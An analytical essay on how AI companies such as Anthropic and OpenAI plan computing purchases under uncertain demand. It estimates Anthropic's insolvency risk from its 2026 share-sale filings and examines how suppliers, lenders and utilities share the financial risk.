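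Bankruptcies leave plenty of records. Five years after the Washington default, the SEC (1988), the US securities regulator, sent Congress a long report on how it happened. In Brisbane, the Clem7 tunnel carried less than a quarter of its forecast traffic, and its owner could not pay the interest on A$1.3 billion of debt to 24 banks. Investors sued and won a $121 million settlement, according to their law firm, Maurice Blackburn. By contrast, Bain's data include a toll road in Georgia, GA 400, that beat its forecast by 17% in its first year and 42% in its fifth, with no need for a court case to establish why.

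This imbalance can make a cautious rule look better than it is. Suppose such a rule would have stopped 20 toll roads. Five of them would have failed and lost $1 billion each, while the other 15 would have made $400 million each. The rule would have cost investors $1 billion overall, but someone who studied only the five failures would conclude that it would have saved $5 billion.

A single failure is also weak evidence that the forecast was bad. If half of all projects have accurate forecasts and a 10% chance of failing, and the other half have overconfident forecasts and a 25% chance, about 29% of failures will come from projects with accurate forecasts. An extreme shortfall is stronger evidence, and evidence that shows the mistake directly, such as the origin of the hundred-day claim, is stronger still.

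Case histories can therefore show how a forecast went wrong, but not how often a 10th-percentile rule prevents failure or whether preventing those failures is worth the lost sales. Answering those questions requires records of both overbuilding and underbuilding. The American and European road data come closer to this than most. Of 3,912 stretches of road, 158 needed fewer lanes than they had and 36 needed one more. But the count includes only projects that went ahead, and it gives a spare lane the same weight as a missing one, though a missing lane may delay thousands of drivers every day.

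## Anthropic's computing commitments, 2025 to 2026

When Amodei described Anthropic's rule in December 2025, he did not know whether revenue in 2026 would be $20 billion or $50 billion. By the end of September 2026, revenue for the year had reached $33.2 billion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the total for the year will be about $50 billion, the top of Amodei's range. He may have meant the annualised rate at the end of the year, but that rate was already $68 billion by the third quarter.

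Anthropic had a very good year, although it had prepared for a bad one. Its filings for a share sale in November 2026 disclose its revenue, cash and contracts, so outsiders can now estimate how large a setback it could survive.

### Growth faster than the plan

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the start of 2026 to more than $30 billion at the end of March. In *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), a Bloomberg interview released in June, Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold growth a year, but revenue more than tripled in a single quarter. His figure of 80-fold growth assumes that revenue triples every quarter for a year, which would multiply it by 81. Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier, but people easily mistake the 80-fold figure for this year-on-year growth.

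Amodei argued that planning for 80-fold growth would have been irrational. Anthropic would have had to prepare for annualised revenue to rise from $9 billion to $720 billion by the end of the year. At 50 cents of compute per dollar of revenue, the compute would have cost $360 billion a year. If revenue had grown only tenfold, to $90 billion, it would have covered a quarter of that cost.

The interviewer, Emily Chang, mentioned reports of strained servers and of customers running out of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. Amodei replied that Anthropic had not bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard", and that a company with enough demand could get more compute in a month or two.

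Anthropic ordered much of the compute it was using in early 2026 well in advance. Krishna Rao, its finance chief, said compute arrives on a schedule the company might have set 12 months earlier. The shortage therefore results mostly from forecasts made around the start of 2025, not from the decision about 2027 that Amodei described in December 2025.

### How Anthropic uses the range

Rao explained the buying process in a May 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*. His team models a range of scenarios over one to two years and works backwards from them to decide how much compute to buy. The range is wide because small differences in growth compound. A company that grows 4% a week is 59 times its original size after two years, and one that grows 5% a week is 160 times its original size.

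Rao said Anthropic wants to be towards the top end of these outcomes. This aim concerns its capacity percentile, so it is compatible with a low solvency percentile. But both aims require the same money unless the company can find compute it doesn't have to pay for in a bad year. Rao said Anthropic therefore builds flexibility into its contracts. It can also run its models on three families of chips, from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, and move most of those chips between research and serving customers within a day.

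That second kind of flexibility is limited because Anthropic keeps a minimum amount of compute for developing models, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. It also lets employees use its models internally, although Rao said the same compute could bring in billions of dollars of revenue.

Rao also said that Anthropic raises money more because of the uncertainty than to cover losses. It had raised $75 billion in the two years from when he joined to May, and it expected another $50 billion from deals with Amazon and Google.

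A summary of the interview, Invest Like the Best's *The Cone of Uncertainty* (2026), lists three developments that could push Anthropic to the low end of its range. Businesses might adopt AI more slowly, larger models might stop improving, or Anthropic might fall behind its competitors. The first two would hurt the whole industry, so they would also lower the resale value of Anthropic's spare compute.

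Rao admitted that Amodei had predicted revenue better than he had. When Rao joined, annualised revenue was about $250 million, and he responded to the plan to reach $1 billion by asking, "in what year?" Anthropic now updates its forecasts much more often than once a quarter, which helps it notice changes in demand early but helps less with commitments it has already signed.

### Costlier compute and slower growth

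Anthropic dealt with the shortage partly by renting compute at short notice. In May it announced a deal to use SpaceX's data centre in Memphis. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, according to the filing quoted by Cape Fear Advisors.

The filing does not give the exact premium for short-term compute. If it cost one and a half times as much as compute under long contracts, Anthropic paid about $1.7 billion extra in the quarter. Anthropic would have incurred this expense because it ordered too little in advance, but if it had ordered more, it would have paid for that capacity every quarter, whether or not it needed it.

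| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7bn | $11.6bn | $17.0bn |
| Increase from previous quarter | – | $6.8bn | $5.4bn |
| Growth from previous quarter | – | 144% | 47% |

Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after its first operating profit in the second. It attributed the loss mainly to the cost of short-term compute and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. This partly fits Amodei's argument that AI companies make a profit when they have underestimated demand, since Anthropic was profitable while it was short of compute and made a loss as it bought more.

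Growth also slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to stronger competition from OpenAI, customers' dislike of several Claude models and concerns about how long Anthropic keeps data from its Fable model. Some people also claimed that customers use less AI in the summer. More compute would not have solved most of these problems, which are a mild form of falling behind competitors.

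Even so, Anthropic was still ahead of its plan. If annualised revenue had grown smoothly from $9 billion at tenfold a year, it would have been about $38 billion in the middle of the third quarter, not $68 billion.

### How binding the contracts are

The strictest commitments are minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which total $276.2 billion. Sean calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026) that they average about $34 billion a year, or half of Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference.

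| Commitment | Amount | When Anthropic can avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Google, to July 2033 | At least $121.3bn | If Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon, to April 2036 | At least $110.0bn | If Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft, to June 2033 | At least $44.9bn | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX, into 2029 | Up to $120.5bn | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
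| Chip leases for Anthropic's own sites, five years | $125.2bn before interest | Rent normally starts only when a lease begins |
| More capacity on Google's chips, 2028 to 2031 | $125bn to $150bn (estimate) | If suppliers don't deliver it or certain conditions aren't met |

The SpaceX contracts commit Anthropic to much less than their headline value of $120.5 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the full capacity will cost about $3.1 billion a month and should be available in December 2026. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, both contracts would end by the end of May 2027, and it would owe less than $19 billion from December onwards.

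But SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic would want to cancel when demand for AI is weak, while SpaceX would have more reason to cancel when it could rent the same machines to someone else at a higher price. Anthropic could therefore lose this capacity in a year when it badly needed it. Cape Fear Advisors points out that the notice periods open before much of the planned replacement capacity arrives.

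The leases belong to a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which partners provide and manage the buildings and power, and Anthropic leases the chips. Anthropic secures data-centre space early but waits to commit to chips until its needs are "more certain". Ordering in stages like this works best if buildings take longer to obtain than chips and cost much less, because Anthropic can then put off most of the spending without delaying the project.

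The conditions or termination rights on $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments protect it less than they seem to, because many of the conditions depend on the supplier. Lambda's contract, for example, includes $34.9 billion that ends if Lambda fails to secure a lease on a building, and Nscale only has to make its best efforts to find financing. If lenders lost confidence in AI, some of these contracts might end just as Anthropic's revenue was falling, which would help. If Anthropic lost customers while lenders stayed confident, the suppliers could still meet their conditions and Anthropic would still owe the money.

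### Why the published totals differ

News reports have given very different totals for these commitments, partly because they count different things.

| Date in 2026 | Total | What it includes | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Over $125bn | Compute deals, mainly with Amazon and Google | Invest Like the Best |
| 26 October | At least $475bn | Cloud compute from the main suppliers | Kahn |
| 26 October | $542bn to $567bn | $417bn of compute deals plus the estimate for 2028 to 2031 | Forlini |
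| 26 October | Up to $750bn | Cloud compute plus chip leases | Kahn |
| 28 October | Roughly $800bn | Compute commitments in the first filing | Mowshowitz |
| 2 November | $895.4bn | All compute and infrastructure commitments, including those with conditions | Cape Fear Advisors |
| 10 November | $900.9bn | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute | EconoTimes |

The four October totals all describe the first public version of the filing. Comparing $475 billion in October with $900.9 billion in November could wrongly suggest that Anthropic nearly doubled its commitments in two weeks. The last two figures are more comparable and differ by only $5.5 billion.

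Anthropic has to pay the $900.9 billion over many years, so none of these totals shows how close it is to insolvency. It has to pay $70.7 billion in the 12 months from October 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

### Customers' shorter commitments

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has, and many can leave at short notice. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. At the end of June, the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, according to Kahn. Even if all of it arrived in the coming year, it would cover less than two months of the payments due.

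According to the filing, an estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who had violated its usage policy.

Customers may not use their right to leave. Rao said in May that the company's annual net dollar retention was over 500%, which means that the customers it had a year earlier, including those who had since left, were together spending more than five times as much. But he said this near the end of an extraordinary surge. Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic has never relied on customers finding it hard to switch. If so, it has to keep its models competitive for as long as its contracts last.

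Anthropic is trying to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. Each contract would raise the revenue the company could count on in a bad year.

### The chance of insolvency in the coming year

The insolvency formula compares a year's bills with revenue and cash. For the 12 months from October 2026, Anthropic's committed payments for compute and infrastructure are $70.7 billion. Its other operating costs in the third quarter, excluding the non-cash donation charges, were about $5.7 billion, or $22.6 billion a year. The bills total about $93 billion, assuming the other costs don't grow.

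At the end of September, Anthropic had $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments, or $131.9 billion in all. The formula gives

probability of insolvency = *F*(93 − 132) = *F*(−39) = 0,

because revenue can't be negative. Anthropic could pay its bills for the year even if every customer left in October. It could still do so if its other costs doubled.

Without the cash, the company would need further growth to pay its bills. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, it would total $68 billion, $25 billion less than the bills. Cape Fear Advisors calculated two paths for the same 12 months. If revenue kept growing at the third quarter's rate, it would total $193.6 billion, easily enough to cover the bills. If growth slowed sharply, it would total $81.7 billion, about $12 billion too little.

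Anthropic's cash came almost entirely from investors. Mowshowitz notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Most of its $104 billion net loss in the first nine months of 2026 came from how it accounted for convertible notes, a kind of debt that can turn into shares, so the loss used up very little cash.

The calculation leaves out $14.8 billion of undrawn credit and other financing that Anthropic could ask for. Google has offered up to $20 billion more, but access depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months. Google can also delay funding if revenue misses targets, which might happen in a bad year.

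Broadcom's financing has a different weakness, since it would help Anthropic through one bad year by making a later one more expensive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic can use the notes to pay its chip rent, and that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full $42 billion and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

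### Later years and the share sale

Anthropic's annual payments are much larger after September 2027. If the $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030 includes the first year's $70.7 billion, the remaining payments average about $117 billion a year. From 2031 to 2045, payments under the existing contracts average only about $30 billion a year. The main danger is therefore weak revenue between late 2027 and 2030.

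Anthropic increased its buffer before those payments began. It planned to sell 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At the middle of that range, the sale would have raised about $59 billion. Anthropic sold 956 million shares at $83 instead, raising about $79.4 billion. Existing shareholders sold another 24 million, bringing the total to $81.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). Seven companies also agreed to buy $26 billion of shares in a private placement.

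The table shows how much revenue Anthropic would need to pay its bills through 2030, assuming that other costs stay at $22.6 billion a year. It excludes fees and interest. The last column uses an invented forecast, in which average yearly revenue over the period has a 10th percentile of $100 billion, a median of $200 billion and a 90th percentile of $400 billion.

| Buffer | Revenue needed in the first year | Average yearly revenue needed through 2030 | Chance of falling short |
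|---|---|---|---|
| None | $93bn | $129bn | 21% |
| Cash and investments in September | $0 | $98bn | 9% |
| After the share sale | $0 | $79bn | 4% |
| After the sale and private placement | $0 | $73bn | 3% |

The new shares do not change the chance of insolvency in the first year, which was already zero. Over the whole period, they lower the average annual revenue Anthropic needs by about $25 billion. If revenue stayed at the third quarter's level, the company would run out of money in about September 2030 instead of spring 2029.

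If the forecast's range was too narrow and $100 billion was really the 25th percentile, the chance of falling short would be 24% before the new money and 16% after it.

Anthropic would probably reduce its bills before the money ran out. It could cancel the SpaceX contracts, sublet compute or cut other spending, and some conditional contracts might end. But its other costs will probably grow, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more compute than it has ordered. If those other costs doubled, it would need average revenue of about $96 billion a year through 2030, even with the new money.

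New equity also protects the company only while the money stays uncommitted. If Anthropic used the $105 billion to support another $105 billion of payments by 2030, it would again need an average of $98 billion a year. It would be as likely to run out of money as it was before raising the equity, though its shareholders would own a larger business.

Anthropic sold more shares than planned, at a higher price, just after reporting 13-fold revenue growth. It might have raised far less after a year of falling revenue.

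### What a good year can show

Anthropic's success in 2026 does not show that planning for the 10th percentile prevents bankruptcy. The rule matters when demand is low, and demand was unusually high, so a reckless firm would also have survived. In the running example, a firm with no cash that committed $31.6 billion would have taken a 50% risk of insolvency, but it would still have made a large profit if demand had been $50 billion.

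The result is stronger evidence about the forecast. Suppose Anthropic's range was equally likely to be accurate or too narrow, and that if it was too narrow, the stated 90th percentile was really the 75th. An outcome above the top of the range would have a 10% chance if the range was accurate and a 25% chance if it was too narrow. After seeing such an outcome, an observer should think there is a 71% chance that the range was too narrow. If the range was also too narrow at the low end, the company was taking more risk than it thought.

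This is weak evidence. Amodei never called $50 billion his 90th percentile, and the whole range might have been too low, which would make the company safer than it thought. One year of results is also too little to tell a bad forecast from good luck.

The year shows some of the downsides of caution for a fast-growing company. Anthropic limited some customers' use, paid extra for compute and may have lost sales that it can't measure. But it kept growing, partly because SpaceX had machines to rent. If no one had offered short-term capacity, the shortage would have been more expensive.

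### Whether Anthropic still follows the rule

Amodei's 2025 remark sounded like a limit on how much compute to buy. By June 2026 he was describing a plan to increase compute tenfold each year, with money from investors as "the buffer against this cone of uncertainty". Both approaches can be consistent with planning for the low end of the demand forecast, because each extra dollar of cash supports another dollar of commitments.

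Anthropic has mostly relied on raising money. It passes the 10th-percentile test for the year to September 2027 because it could pay that year's commitments without any revenue. Later years are less certain. The filing warns that Anthropic must expand its revenue rapidly to meet its commitments, and that it expects growth to slow. Both statements are compatible with the rule if the company's 10th-percentile forecast still includes some growth.

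With the new money and no further commitments, Anthropic would fail the test through 2030 only if it believed there was more than a 10% chance that revenue would average less than about $73 billion a year. That threshold is 8% above the third quarter's annualised revenue, and would be 41% above it if Anthropic's other costs doubled. Anthropic hasn't published the forecast needed to tell whether it passes.

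## The case for building ahead, and who carries the risk

A month before Amodei described his rule, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defended nearly the opposite policy. OpenAI expected to end 2025 with annualised revenue of just over $20 billion and planned to commit about $1.4 trillion to computing infrastructure over eight years (CIOL, 2025). Altman wrote that the risk of having too little compute was "more significant and more likely than the risk of having too much" (quoted in PC Gamer, 2025). He argued that large projects take years to build and that OpenAI was already limiting customers' use and delaying new features.

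The heads of two much richer companies had made similar arguments. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and its parent company, told analysts on Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that misspending "a couple hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that building too slowly was the greater risk, as Lazarus (2025) reported in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*.

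In the newsvendor calculation, Altman's claim justifies buying more compute, but it can't show that $1.4 trillion is the right total. Limits on customers' use in November 2025 are good evidence that OpenAI had too little compute then, but much weaker evidence about how much it will need in 2030.

### What each argument changes

Companies give several arguments for building ahead, and some justify a larger commitment without making it safer. The table applies each argument to the running example, in which a firm with no cash earns up to $2 for each dollar of compute. The amounts in the second column are assumptions.

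| Argument | Change to the example | Most profitable commitment | Chance of insolvency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $15.8bn | 2.6% |
| Lost customers never return | Each $1 of business turned away also costs $1 of later profit | $20.1bn | 10% |
| The first company gains a lasting lead | Each missing $1 of compute costs $9 | $25bn | 26% |
| Spare compute has other uses | Spare compute earns back half its cost in cash | $18.4bn | 0.4% |
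| Other businesses can absorb a loss | The firm makes $10bn a year elsewhere | $15.8bn | below 0.1% |

Lost customers and a lasting lead both raise the cost of a shortage, so the firm should buy more and accept more risk. Profits from other businesses can help the firm survive a bad investment, but they don't improve the investment itself, so the best commitment stays the same.

The evidence that customers leave for good is mixed. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, released in November 2026, took 5.9% of customers' API consumption (use of models through other software), compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. If customers choose again with each new model, a company that turns some away for lack of compute can win them back later, but it can also lose customers when it has enough compute.

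Zuckerberg mainly argued that if superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people, is possible in three years, a company that has built on a five-year timeline will be badly placed for what he considers the most important technology in history. If building early wastes $200 billion unless superintelligence arrives early, and there is a 20% chance that it does, building early pays off on average only if the lead is worth more than $800 billion. At a 10% chance, the lead must be worth more than $1.8 trillion. If five equally strong companies all build early, each has only a fifth of the chance of getting the lead, so the lead would have to be worth five times as much. Pre-emption is so expensive for rivals for the same reason.

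In Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg said that if superintelligence arrived late, the company could use spare compute to improve its recommendations and advertising, which were short of compute at the time. It could also sell computing services, though it had not yet done so. In the worst case, he said, Meta would have built a couple of years too early and would suffer "some loss and depreciation" while it grew into the capacity.

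That loss could still be large, because servers that last five years and sit idle for two lose 40% of their working life. Pichai also argued that surplus infrastructure would have a long useful life, but this is truer of buildings than of chips. Servers were the largest part of Alphabet's capital spending that quarter.

Using spare compute for advertising is also safer than planning to rent it out, because advertising revenue depends less on demand for AI services. In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said supply met only about 70% of demand, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. But by early December, The Information was reporting unsold servers and falling rental rates for Nvidia's chips.

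The large technology companies can also afford big mistakes. Meta made an operating profit of $20.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025, so a $200 billion mistake would cost it about two and a half years of profit at that rate. Gerut (2026) reported that Alphabet planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026, and Pichai (2026) said in the *Q2 2026 earnings call* that its revenue had grown by 24% in a year. Zuckerberg said that Meta would survive if AI disappointed, but that OpenAI and Anthropic depended on continuing to raise money.

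OpenAI therefore has the reasons for building ahead that increase the danger, but much less of the protection. It has some protection because it can use spare compute for research, and Altman has suggested selling it to other companies.

Amodei was criticizing companies in that position when he said in February 2026 that some competitors "don't really understand the risks they're taking". The Decoder took this as a jab at OpenAI in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei suggests OpenAI doesn't "really understand the risks"* (2026). But Altman had already accepted that his bet might fail. "If we screw up and can't fix it, we should fail," he wrote, adding that other companies would carry on serving customers. His answer addresses whether OpenAI deserves to survive, but not what happens to the suppliers and lenders that have built for it.

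### OpenAI's plans and its revenue

OpenAI cut its spending target early in 2026 and then raised it again.

| Date | Planned spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About $1.4tn | Eight years | $175bn |
| February 2026 | About $600bn | To 2030 | $120bn |
| July 2026, press reports | $750bn | To 2030 | $150bn |
| July 2026, company presentation | About $856bn | 2026 to 2030 | $171bn |

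People who thought OpenAI had been reckless welcomed the February cut. In a March report republished by Newsfilter, Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, said the company had realised that the market did not necessarily appreciate its approach. By July, Hess (2026) reported a 25% increase in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*. Stan (2026) described a presentation with a still higher figure, $856bn, in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

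In the presentation, planned yearly spending was almost back to the average under the original $1.4 trillion plan. This comparison is rough, because the original plan covered a longer period and the July figure includes infrastructure that the February one may have left out. Osmonbekov (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. To reach $856 billion by the end of 2030, it would have to spend an average of about $200 billion a year from 2027 through 2030.

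These figures are plans that OpenAI could still change. Its signed contracts come to $730.4 billion at face value, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). The largest are with Oracle, for about $300 billion, and Microsoft, for $250 billion. Outsiders can work out what Anthropic would owe in a bad year but not what OpenAI would, because most of OpenAI's cancellation terms are not public.

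Altman has shown little regret about the pace. In a July 2026 interview, he recalled that OpenAI had worried in early 2025 that revenue would not keep up with the compute it was buying, so it started consumer and media products that could use the chips if sales grew slowly. According to 龙, in *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, he said the worry now sounded absurd because the industry's revenue had grown more steeply than anyone expected. In the newsvendor model, those products were a way to lower the cost of surplus compute, but Altman thought they had spread the company too thin.

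In August Sam Altman told TIME that OpenAI was slowing down, but ThePrint's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (2026) presents this as a decision about safety, not about buying less compute. 鲍 and 张 report that in September an unnamed person told the New York Times that OpenAI still felt very short of compute.

虎嗅网 reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's own expectation for the quarter. People familiar with the matter partly blamed the lukewarm response to GPT-6.2. OpenAI was still gaining customers, and announced in December that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying users.

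Two flat months don't prove that OpenAI has ordered too much, especially after revenue grew by almost 50% in the third quarter, but its plans leave little room for a longer pause. According to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026), the company expects to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. The 2027 forecast assumes revenue will triple from $35 billion to about $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion all year and costs did not change, OpenAI would use up $95 billion instead. Costs would fall somewhat, though, because the company would be serving less demand than planned.

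Raising that money would be hard. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November, according to 虎嗅网. OpenAI has no credit rating from the main agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Investors are hesitating just as revenue has fallen short, so the company can't treat money it hasn't raised as a cash buffer.

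### Suppliers that guarantee the loans

When an AI company can't pay, whoever financed its capacity bears the loss. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind part of Anthropic's capacity and finds that Anthropic's suppliers have promised to cover much of any loss.

The largest piece is $34.5 billion of loans for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. Investors lend the money in stages to a company set up for the purpose, which buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The rent repays the loans. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. Broadcom must then cover what senior lenders are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Junior lenders have no such guarantee and are repaid last.

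If Anthropic defaulted after the whole loan had been paid out but before repaying any of it, the losses would depend on the resale value of the racks.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose (of $30bn) | Junior lenders lose (of $4.5bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32bn | $0 | $0 | $2.5bn |
| $15bn | $15bn | $0 | $4.5bn |
| Nothing | $29bn | $1bn | $4.5bn |

The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. Most of the senior debt pays 5.75% interest, while the junior debt pays 8.5%. Epoch AI points out that part of this gap exists because senior lenders are repaid first, so the gap is an upper limit on what the guarantee is worth. For the $24 billion of debt at 5.75%, that limit is about $660 million a year.

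Google provides similar support for the buildings. Five projects have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres, which they will lease to a company called Fluidstack for Anthropic's use. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google covers part of the loss. At one site, Google received rights to buy shares in the developer in return for this support.

Epoch AI concludes that a lack of financing is unlikely to stop AI companies from expanding soon. Investors agreed to much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in 2026, which is good evidence that they will lend against future growth, but not that the loans are safe. The first racks have only begun to arrive, and lenders have not yet seen how the arrangement works after a default.

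The guarantees reduce one kind of risk, because Broadcom and Google have more varied sources of income than Anthropic and can absorb a loss that might ruin a small data-centre developer. If Anthropic failed because its customers had moved to Google's models, Google might also benefit. But in an industry-wide slump, Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantees while selling fewer chips, and the racks would sell for less.

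Cheaper loans also allow companies to build more. Broadcom and its partners describe the deal as the first in a programme to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028 for AI companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. If Broadcom guaranteed $30 billion for each gigawatt, it would be backing about $600 billion of debt at 20 gigawatts. The real figure would probably be lower, because the first deal covers slightly more than one gigawatt, later borrowers may need less support, and the exposure shrinks as they repay. Even so, the combined guarantees may be more than Broadcom can bear, although it can easily bear the first.

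### Chipmakers and electricity companies

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, has been more cautious about taking this risk. In January 2026 its chief executive, C. C. Wei, told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion that year, and he said investing carelessly would be a disaster. He had asked cloud companies for evidence that AI was helping their businesses. A new chip factory takes two to three years to build, so most of the spending would add no capacity that year.

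The technology analyst Ben Thompson argued the same month that TSMC's caution transfers the risk to its customers. TSMC avoids paying for idle factories, while AI and cloud companies lose the revenue they could have earned with more chips. These companies have few other suppliers, so TSMC may lose little by making them wait. Thompson thought the customers should help rival chipmakers become real alternatives.

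The critical ratio shows why TSMC and its customers want different amounts of capacity. If an unused unit of capacity costs TSMC $1 and a missing unit costs it $1 of profit, TSMC should build for median demand. If each missing unit also costs chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers a combined $8, the industry as a whole would do best with enough capacity for the 90th percentile of demand. TSMC has no reason to build that much unless its customers share the cost of idle factories, for example by paying in advance.

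TSMC's caution also keeps AI companies from overcommitting, since they can't sign contracts for chips that nobody can make. The AI companies' customers bear part of the burden through higher prices and limits on use.

Electricity companies face the same problem when a data centre asks for a connection. They may have to build power lines and substations that nobody else needs, and if the data centre closes or uses less power than planned, other customers pay for them. Regulators have responded with minimum charges. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved a rule requiring large new data centres served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they request, for up to 12 years. A data centre that asks for 100 megawatts and uses 40 would pay as if it had used 85. In November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved 14-year contracts for Dominion Energy's largest new customers, with minimum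 charges of 85% for power lines and 60% for generation.

Minimum charges shift risk from households to the data centre as a fixed cost, so the company behind it needs more revenue to stay solvent. They can also reduce unnecessary building. After Ohio introduced its rule, data centres' requests for power fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Many of the missing requests were presumably speculative or duplicates of requests elsewhere, though the rule may also have driven away some data centres that would have used the power.

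A minimum charge reduces risk only if the company that owes it pays. The Washington nuclear bonds also relied on promises to pay for unused capacity, and those promises failed when a court ruled them invalid. Ohio therefore requires data centres to show they can afford the charges, and to pay a fee if they leave early. The rule gives less protection if a large AI company's failure causes several data-centre operators to fail too.

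### A small number of buyers and suppliers

The main weakness in these arrangements is that so many depend on the same two customers. AIStockWire counts $1.57 trillion in signed contracts for AI compute at face value. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of that total, and the next largest buyer, Microsoft, for less than 5%. Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon are the suppliers for more than half.

Oracle is particularly exposed. 鲍 and 张 reported that it had $638 billion of contracted future revenue. If that includes the whole OpenAI contract, nearly half of it depends on one company whose revenue has stopped growing. Oracle had also spent $23.7 billion more cash than it brought in, and planned to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity to keep building. If OpenAI paid late, Oracle's lenders and shareholders could bear much of the loss. Microsoft has a similar amount of contracted revenue but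 much larger profits from other businesses.

Nvidia reduced a similar exposure. It had signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its largest customers, but bought a $30 billion stake instead, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). A chipmaker that invests in a customer can lose both its investment and future sales if the customer fails.

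Spreading a loss across many suppliers makes it easier to absorb when one AI company fails for reasons of its own, but helps much less when the AI companies fail together.

Contracts of this size may also give partners a reason to rescue a failing customer. Matt Calkins, who runs the software company Appian, argued that OpenAI was making big deals with so many partners that they would not want it to fail, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

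The government could become the last of these partners. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said a federal "backstop" could help finance data centres. Altman denied that OpenAI wanted government guarantees, and David Sacks, who advised the president on AI, ruled out a bailout (Tom's Hardware, *Sam Altman backs away from OpenAI's statements*, 2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren still asked Altman in January 2026 when OpenAI would seek a taxpayer bailout (Office of Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Presses OpenAI CEO on Spending Commitments and Bailout Requests*, 2026).

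Taxpayers can take on some of the risk without a bailout. Days before Friar's remark, OpenAI asked the government to extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres. If a credit covered a quarter of the compute bill in the running example, the firm's most profitable compute order would rise from $15.8 billion to $17.7 billion, and taxpayers would pay $4.4 billion of that whether or not anyone used the compute.
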